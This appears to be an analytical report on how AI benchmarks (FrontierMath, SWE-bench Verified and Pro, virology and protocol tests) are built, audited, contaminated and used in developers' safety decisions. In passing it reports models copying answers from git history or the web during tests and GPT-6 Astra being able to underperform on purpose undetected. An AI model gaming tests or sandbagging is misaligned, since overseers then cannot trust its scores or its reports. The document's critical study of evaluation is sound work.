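
Disclosure solved only part of the problem. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, which addresses the contributors' main complaint. But OpenAI's rivals still have to compete on problems that only OpenAI can study. Epoch AI could have avoided this by giving every developer the same access, or none, if OpenAI had been willing to pay on those terms.

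Other money was available for at least some of the work. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant for improvements that included a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians do. A grant of that size might not have paid for 300 problems. It was therefore reasonable for Epoch AI to take OpenAI's money, but not to agree to hide its source while mathematicians were deciding whether to contribute.

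### Tier 4 and the errors in the problems

Tier 4 appeared on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The table shows how quickly the best score has risen. Version 2 is the corrected set from June 2026, and its counts are calculated from the percentages.

| System | Version | Score | Problems solved |
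|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 1 | 48% | 23 of 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 83.0% | 34 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The harness explains part of this rise. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that used its own tools and had no limit on tokens or calls to the model. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress. Some solutions also avoided the intended difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Epoch AI's rules allow models to look up papers.

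The problems contained many errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a faulty grader for one Tier 4 problem and a faulty statement in another. 量子位 reports that OpenAI then found more mistakes than expected, which led Epoch AI to start its own audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems, and mathematicians checked what the models flagged. By 11 May, the audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

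Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June 2026. It corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. The changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. As with Humanity's Last Exam, wrong answers in the key had kept even a perfect solver below 100%, so some of the jump in scores between the two versions comes from the corrections. Mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and Epoch AI had used them for a year and a half before it found most of the errors. Secrecy probably contributed to the delay, since few outsiders could check the solutions.

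### GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 97.6%, rounded to 98% in the text. Version 2 of Tier 4 has 43 problems, but Epoch AI normally scores models only on the 41 private ones. The reported score matches 40 out of 41, whereas 42 out of 43 is 97.7%. In the same table, Claude Fable 5's 87.8% (36 out of 41) and Claude Opus 5's 73.2% (30 out of 41) also fit a total of 41 problems but not 43. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% fits neither total exactly, but it is much closer to 34 out of 41, which is 82.9%, than to any fraction of 43.

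Each problem is therefore worth 2.4 percentage points. 量子位 gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, which differs from OpenAI's figure by one problem. Even for Astra, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems extends down to about 87%.

OpenAI had only 28 of the 48 private problems in version 1. The revision removed seven problems, leaving 41, which include at least 13 of the 20 held out from OpenAI. Unless OpenAI has received more since, it couldn't have tested Astra on all 41 without Epoch AI. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved at least 12 of the held-out ones. If those stayed secret, memorised solutions can't explain that result.

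By 12 September, Astra had solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This means that at least one model has solved each problem at least once, which is a much more lenient measure than pass@1. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

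OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "end of one era, start of another." The remark is fair given the scores, but a customer reading it should also know that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath.

### Unsolved problems and a fixed budget

Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems, for which no developer can hold the answers. It introduced a pilot version of *FrontierMath*'s Open Problems with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Each solution must be something that is hard to find but that a program can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. The checking programs are difficult to write, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. It also estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

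In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ask for complete proofs instead. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From 652 open problems, he selected 68 conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

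Companies tend to announce the problems their models solve and leave out the failures, the cost and any human help. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They published the problems and the harness. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 per attempt, Astra would cost roughly $10,000 per solved problem.

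The budget affected the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to cost $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and disqualified one solution that had cost $405. That solution disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. With a limit of $405, Astra would have scored 4.4% instead of 2.9%, and a price cut would have the same effect without any change to the model.

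Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, so its successes are unlikely to be chance. With larger budgets and different setups, it solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, for more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. There are no comparable repeated attempts for the other four models, which solved none, so Astra's lead over them is less certain than its ability to solve these particular problems.

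The scores probably understate mathematical ability, because a model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the extreme example of another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists outside solutions separately and does not count them toward any model's score, because they did not come from an attempt under the fixed budget. To limit contamination in later models, Epoch AI can exclude every problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. Excluding all 17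 would leave 51. As of that date, the latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems.

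## SWE-bench Verified: a safety test that became a launch figure and was withdrawn

Unlike FrontierMath, whose problems are new and mostly secret, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from public software projects, where programmers had already reported each problem and published the repair. Professional developers checked these existing tasks instead of writing new ones. OpenAI organised the check in 2024 because it wanted to use the benchmark in safety decisions. Eighteen months later, OpenAI advised other companies to stop reporting its scores.

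### From a bug report to hidden tests

A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that a function called kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). One of the project's programmers then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the code) with a fix and a new test, which failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code.

SWE-bench turns records like this into tasks. A model receives the bug report and a copy of the project from just before the repair, but never sees the tests. Its edited code must pass the new tests from the pull request and the project's older ones.

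For kernS, the new test checks that the expression from the bug report gives the right result, so any working fix passes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good task and contrasts it with one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether he was missing something. The project's programmers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording, including two version numbers, that they chose in a discussion the model can't read. A model that made the setting work would fail, although this is a sensible response to the report.

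### What the developers removed

At the time, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had a risk category for model autonomy. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the category's "Medium" level, and SWE-bench was one of several tests OpenAI used to track it. A test that rejects correct repairs makes a model look less capable than it is, which could lead a developer to apply too few safeguards.

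OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original benchmark. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and, separately, on whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received at least one rating of 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other problems included, OpenAI removed 68.3%.

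This rule also removes many sound tasks. If each developer wrongly flags 10% of them, three developers together remove 27% (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted this to get cleaner results. If each developer notices a real flaw 60% of the time, all three miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4³), but only if their mistakes are independent. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, and when a flaw is hard to see without knowing the project well, three reviews may be little better than one.

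About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many of the longest ones as it could and chose the rest of the final 500 at random. Even so, by the developers' estimates, only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of this rise could be because the new set had easier tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, so removing unfair tasks probably helped too. OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks, since the bug reports and fixes were public.

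### A standard figure in launches

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic began to place SWE-bench Verified scores beside their other headline results, and how the scores also appeared in sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. The best models scored over 70% by September 2025. In the six months before OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026, the highest score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

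Those six points amount to 30 of the 500 tasks. A score of 80.9% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead in a launch table, or five tasks, is weak evidence that one model is better at programming. The slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether models were failing the remaining tasks because the tasks were faulty.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

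In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task, from a Python tool called Pylint, is to produce diagrams that show the types of variables. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three bugs, and the benchmark tests all three but describes only one. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

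The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported it as a share of all the benchmark's tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. For the overall rate to reach 59.4%, 215 of the other 362 tasks would also have to be flawed. This is unlikely, at least for flaws of the same kind, because o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests must accept at least one solution. Some of those tests may have the opposite flaw and accept incomplete repairs, which an audit of failures would not reveal.

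Models pass some of the 82 flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, which is slightly more than the whole rise of the previous six months. If no model could pass any of the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model would have been within three points of it.

According to SWE-bench's website, the 2024 review ensured that the descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable. The audit shows that about one task in six did not meet that description. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

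### How OpenAI looked for memorised repairs

One of those 31 tasks came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require an "edit_only" parameter, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, after the version in the task, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model then added the parameter. Unfair tests therefore make memorisation more useful, because a model that remembers the later code can meet a requirement it could not work out through skill alone.

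OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated each reply for details that the questions had not supplied. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and staff then read the examples that OpenAI published.

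| Model questioned | What the prompt gave away | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's number and part of a sentence from the bug report | The exact condition added by the repair, including a check for a missing password that the hint doesn't mention |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task's number and its topic | The lines that the repair deleted, with the programmer's comment word for word |
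| Gemini 3 Flash | The task's number | The main details of the bug report and the change made by the repair |

The Gemini example is the strongest, because a task number reveals almost nothing about the answer. The Claude example is weaker, because the lines that Opus recited were already in the project before the repair, where a model taking the test could read them. Reciting them shows that Opus had learned the project's code, but only suggests that it remembered the repair.

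OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. The examples support this, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so nobody can calculate how much memorisation raised the scores. OpenAI goes beyond this evidence when it also claims that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in programming ability.

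Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that public data does not make such benchmarks invalid. He points out that models score around 0% when a benchmark first appears, which suggests that they have not memorised the answers. The repairs in SWE-bench were on the public web before the benchmark existed, so the low early scores are good evidence that exposure alone did not enable early models to solve the tasks. They are weaker evidence about later models, which may remember more of their training data and have probably seen more copies of the tasks. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise from 33% to 81%, but it could explain much of a five-task lead.

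### SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement

In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, until better ones existed. Deng, Da and colleagues designed it to correct the weaknesses of its predecessor (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, while the average solution in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines across four files.

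Pro has 1,865 tasks. Scale AI published 731 and kept 858 as a holdout set. The other 276 come from private code that it bought from start-ups. Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected the licences to discourage companies from training on the code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* calls the approach "non-contamination by design", which is too strong for code that anyone can download. When OpenAI checked in February, it found some memorisation of Pro, though much less than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

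Deng and colleagues also tried to make the tests fairer. They had people add a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call. This should prevent failures like the one in the Pylint task, though they acknowledge that a correct solution could still fail. When they removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the fall to valid solutions failing the tests, but the additions also give the model more information about what to build.

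### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

The best published score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first figure comes from the original summary by Deng and colleagues, who tested GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and limited each attempt to $2. At high effort with the same limit, GPT-5 scored 25.9%. In the paper's main results, which don't mention a cost limit, it scored 41.8%. The rise from 41.8% is 38.5 points instead of 57, so about a third of the apparent progress may come from more generous settings.

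Some models also found the answers during the test. Software projects usually record every change in a system called git, and in some setups the model could read the later repair there. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor examined successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model had retrieved the repair from git or the web in 63% of them. When Cursor blocked the git history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

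Opus had looked up the repairs for tasks worth about 55 of its original 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, Opus could solve about three quarters of them without looking up the repair. Cursor competes with Anthropic in selling coding models, but its own Composer 2.5 showed a similar drop.

Evaluators can stop models from copying answers from git without dropping the benchmark. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report from August, still includes Pro but changed the test environment so that models could not find the answers in the git logs. Artificial Analysis instead removed Pro from its index of coding tools in mid-June because some models had copied fixes.

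### The retraction of July 2026

OpenAI published its audit of Pro on 8 July. An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran the flagged tasks' tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* combines the two reviews and estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken.

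| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 286 flagged by a filter |
| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

As a share of the whole benchmark, Pro had a higher rate of confirmed faults than Verified. OpenAI's headline figures, 59.4% for Verified and 30% for Pro, aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of the tasks selected for close review and the second is a share of the whole set. Even the whole-set comparison is rough, because OpenAI screened every task in the Pro audit and also counted tests that accept incomplete solutions. Both whole-set figures could be too low, since they leave out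 faulty tasks that were never selected for close review.

Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, despite the added requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

A model can sometimes pass a broken task. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but by the agents' and the researcher's count, at most 531 tasks were sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Tests that accept incomplete solutions can't explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks according to the agents and about 69 according to the engineers. In the others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement,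 remembered the fix or found it in the git history.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and named no replacement. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. OpenAI considers pull requests a poor source of tasks because programmers write the accompanying tests to check one particular change, and they settle many details in conversation.

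### Who decides which tests count

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, withdrew its support, recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor and then rejected that too. It was selling coding models throughout. The Decoder suggested in February that the first withdrawal might be partly strategic, since contamination can make rivals look better. By July, OpenAI also had a reason to dislike Pro. In the Artificial Analysis index, its coding tool Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After Artificial Analysis replaced Pro, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro in the same week that it launched its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

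A grudge against Scale AI is a poor explanation for the retraction. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI was dropping Scale AI as a supplier because it needed more specialised expertise, but OpenAI recommended Scale AI's benchmark eight months later.

The evidence for the faults doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Anyone can read the Pylint task and see that the function name is missing, and the first audit found mistakes in a benchmark that OpenAI had helped to build. Anthropic had also found signs of memorisation. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic still published scores for Claude Opus 4.7, with a footnote about possibly memorised tasks in both benchmarks, and OpenAI published a Pro score for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a similar warning.

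Ganhotra makes a stronger criticism, that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, although it had released all of the developers' ratings in 2024. If other evaluators had the 2026 verdicts, they could check them, recalculate every model's score on the sound tasks alone and see whether the ranking changed. The tasks were already public, so releasing the verdicts would have revealed few new answers. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, any unstated requirements in its tests and how models score on any cleaner subset.

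The missing verdicts matter for safety too, because OpenAI says that results like these inform its release decisions. Unfair tests lower a model's score, while memorisation and copied repairs raise it. Without results for each task, an outsider can't tell whether a score overstates or understates the model's ability to work alone.

Some developers now report coding benchmarks that only they can run. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and no information about how it had built or checked the test. As with FrontierMath's private problems, outsiders can't check these tasks for mistakes.

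## Biology and chemistry tests: how scores enter safety decisions

Developers test models on biology and chemistry mainly to rule out a danger. If a model can't answer questions that a working virologist can, it probably can't guide a beginner through a virologist's work, and the developer can release it without special safeguards. A high score removes one reason for thinking the model safe, but it doesn't prove that the model could guide a beginner, because a model that answers written questions well may still be of little use in a laboratory.

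### The rule-out argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A model needs a certain ability to give dangerous help, such as working out why an experiment failed.
2. The test measures that ability, and any model that has it would score about as well as the experts.
3. The model's score is close to the best it can do.
4. The score is clearly below the experts' score.

If all four are true, the model lacks the ability and can't give the help.

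Premise 1 is false if users can get the missing skill elsewhere, for instance from a video, and need the model only for something the test doesn't cover. Premise 2 depends on the answer key and the choice of experts. If the developer compares the model with the pooled answer of many experts, the threshold may be higher than the level of skill needed to cause harm, so a model capable enough to be dangerous could look safe.

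Premise 3 is the hardest to establish, because a poor set-up or a refusal lowers a score just as a lack of ability does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an example involving ChatGPT agent, a version of OpenAI's assistant that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for the user. The product apparently changed while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was testing it on two sets of biology questions. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without the long chains of searches it had used before, and scored lower than o3, an older model. Anyone who saw only those scores would have thought the new product less capable. A model can also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do so undetected when testers pushed it to.

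OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or tools might bring out more. But a developer needs an upper bound to rule out a danger, so it has to argue separately that a better-equipped user wouldn't get much more out of the model.

Premise 4 is statistical. On 108 questions, a score of 42% has a standard error of 4.7 points, so a model has to score about 9 points below a fixed baseline before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. OpenAI's published intervals are narrower because they cover only the variation between attempts at the same questions. The company acknowledges that these intervals can understate the uncertainty for small question sets.

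A made-up example shows why low scores are more informative than high ones. Suppose a developer gives a new model a 20% chance of being dangerous before any testing. Dangerous models beat the expert baseline 95% of the time, and harmless models beat it 60% of the time, because many models know a lot of biology without being much use to an attacker. The chance that the model is dangerous is then:

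after a low score: (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 3%

after a high score: (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 28%

The low score makes it very unlikely that the model is dangerous, while the high score barely changes the estimate. Once all models beat the expert baseline, dangerous or not, the estimate stays at 20% and the test no longer helps with the decision. This can happen long before scores approach 100%.

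### The question sets

SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each of the test's 322 questions describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The writers looked for practical knowledge that is hard to find on the web. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own areas, even with internet access, while o3 scored 43.8%. TakeOverBench lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. TakeOverBench chose to track this test because developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which makes results from different companies easier to compare.

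Specialists averaged 22% on the test, so a model can beat the average specialist and still get most of the questions wrong. The test was therefore already of little use for ruling out dangerous capabilities when it was released.

OpenAI uses a related set of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, on which people average 40%. Every model in the ChatGPT agent comparison scored higher, including GPT-4o from 2024. The 40% baseline is nearly twice that of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI doesn't state how many people took part, though STREAM requires this detail.

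FutureHouse's LAB-Bench includes a question set called ProtocolQA. Each question introduces a serious error into a common published laboratory procedure, describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of these and gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus scored 54%. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for a version of o3 with web access, a lead of about one question over the median scientist. After the company removed more contaminated results, o3's score fell below the median.

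Another set, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers tacit knowledge, meaning things that people usually learn only by doing the work or by asking someone who has. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. All the models OpenAI compared in July 2025 scored between the two, so whether they outperformed experts depended on the baseline used. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported a score in the same range, 69%, for GPT-4o on a set with the same description, using a majority vote over ten answers.

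The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which later made Humanity's Last Exam, released WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security test background knowledge close to dangerous information, so that the makers could publish them without revealing the information itself. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly when the test appeared, which left little room to separate later models.

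| Test | Human baseline | Earlier model score | Later model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, average virologist | o3: 43.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 48% |
| OpenAI's set of 350 virology questions | 40%, average | GPT-4o: above 40% | ChatGPT agent: above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA with free answers | 42% median, 54% consensus | o3: 43% before the clean-up, lower after it | ChatGPT agent: highest of the group, but below 42% |
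| Tacit knowledge | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | GPT-4o: 69%, majority vote | ChatGPT agent: between 63% and 80% |

By mid-2025, ProtocolQA was the only one of these four sets on which OpenAI's models still scored below every expert baseline.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the "High" level as the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it treated the model as High and switched on the safeguards for that level, but stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product in the category and that the classification means the model can give novices meaningful help. However, OpenAI had applied the classification as a precaution and had not shown that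 the model met the definition.

None of the question sets was enough to decide the agent's classification. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology. It scored above 20% in every category of a set of long written questions, but OpenAI gives no human baseline for them. It still did worse than a typical scientist on ProtocolQA, and a developer that applied the rule-out argument strictly could have used that result to justify a lower classification.

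OpenAI relied mainly on the trend. It considered its earlier models to be on the cusp of High already, and reasoned that several improvements could together cross the threshold even if each looked minor.

That reasoning is sound, because small test sets can't detect small gains. If each new model gained three points on ProtocolQA, no single gain would stand out against a standard error of nearly five points, but the total gain after five releases would be 15 points. A developer that waited for a clear jump between consecutive models might never act. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as precautionary and offered it as a model for other developers.

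Eight experts at SecureBio also tested the agent by hand, using questions that o3 usually failed and control questions that o3 always answered correctly. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the 10 control questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones, much like o3. On 10 very difficult questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent got 4 right, while o3 averaged 1.5.

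This was the report's clearest gain on any set of questions, but the set had only ten. If the agent had o3's 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still get at least four right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 typically got wrong, which favours any other model, just as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam did. However, the result fits what the product was built to do, and two virologists who spent about ten hours with it noticed the same strength. It found obscure publications, cited them accurately, and could handle several parts of a complex request in one conversation.

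Seven other specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model trained not to refuse. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a 1-to-10 scale. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and thought beginners would still need practical skill and judgement. The model also made errors that could lead a partly trained person to lose months of work. This evidence is mixed on OpenAI's threshold, which is about novices, because the specialists also worried about a resourceful beginner who kept trying.

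Experts had more influence on the next level up, "Critical", which covers help with new kinds of threat. No question set in the report measures such help directly. Specialists from Signature Science tried to get the model to assist with novel designs. They found that it summarised published work well but added little beyond existing resources, and they rated none of the sessions as Critical.

OpenAI has continued to treat its main models as High since then, including the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the GPT-5.6 models released in ChatGPT in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra also remains at High in biology and chemistry, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, though it reached Critical in cybersecurity. Once a company treats one model as High, it has little reason to repeat the argument for a stronger one, and the open question is whether the new model is Critical.

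### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with virology questions, LAB-Bench, expert probing and trials that measured how much the model helped people plan. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave the level of help covered by its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026, reports that under a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic put less emphasis on ruling single abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The model had saturated many of the tests, so the conclusion depended more on judgement. Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1.

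When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The CB-1 classification needs little new evidence. Writing about the model released in July, thezvi observed in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic treats a new model as past any threshold that it already treats earlier models as having passed.

Anthropic based the CB-2 half of its decision on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had judged to fall short of CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests, and it hadn't improved on several of those weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could not adequately replace scarce human expertise.

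The weaknesses mattered more than any total score. For example, thezvi reports that Opus 5 did marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, but that Anthropic considered it weaker overall because it spent effort on unproductive checks of its own work and misjudged how much a task required. These are faults in carrying out a long project, and a question with a one-line answer is unlikely to reveal them. They may also be easier to work around than a gap in knowledge. If a skilled user can prevent over-engineering with better instructions, premise 3 is in doubt again.

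The comparison also relies on the earlier judgement, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. Anthropic had already called its June decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A series of models could also cross the threshold even if each was "only modestly different" from the one before, and OpenAI worried about this kind of step in 2025. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking whether specific weaknesses remain, which works as long as those weaknesses are what keeps a model below CB-2.

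Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the company's policy changes. Opus 5.5 and the models assessed in early 2026 may therefore have been judged by different standards, which would make their findings harder to compare.

Expert input to this decision came largely from the work on Mythos 5.1. An outside review by MCNAIR, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a mix of human-run and automated tests meant to show whether the model could replace the highly specialised people a well-funded team would need. The review points out how much the assessment depends on labour-intensive tests. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

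Human-run tests can detect failures that a question set misses, but they are slow and hard to repeat. Anthropic released several major models between May and September. If it can't run a full set of expert trials on each one, it has to rely on comparisons.

Outside testing before the launch added limited evidence on this point. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as external testers. METR (2026) spent ten business days on five tasks to see whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not examine biology or try to verify any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

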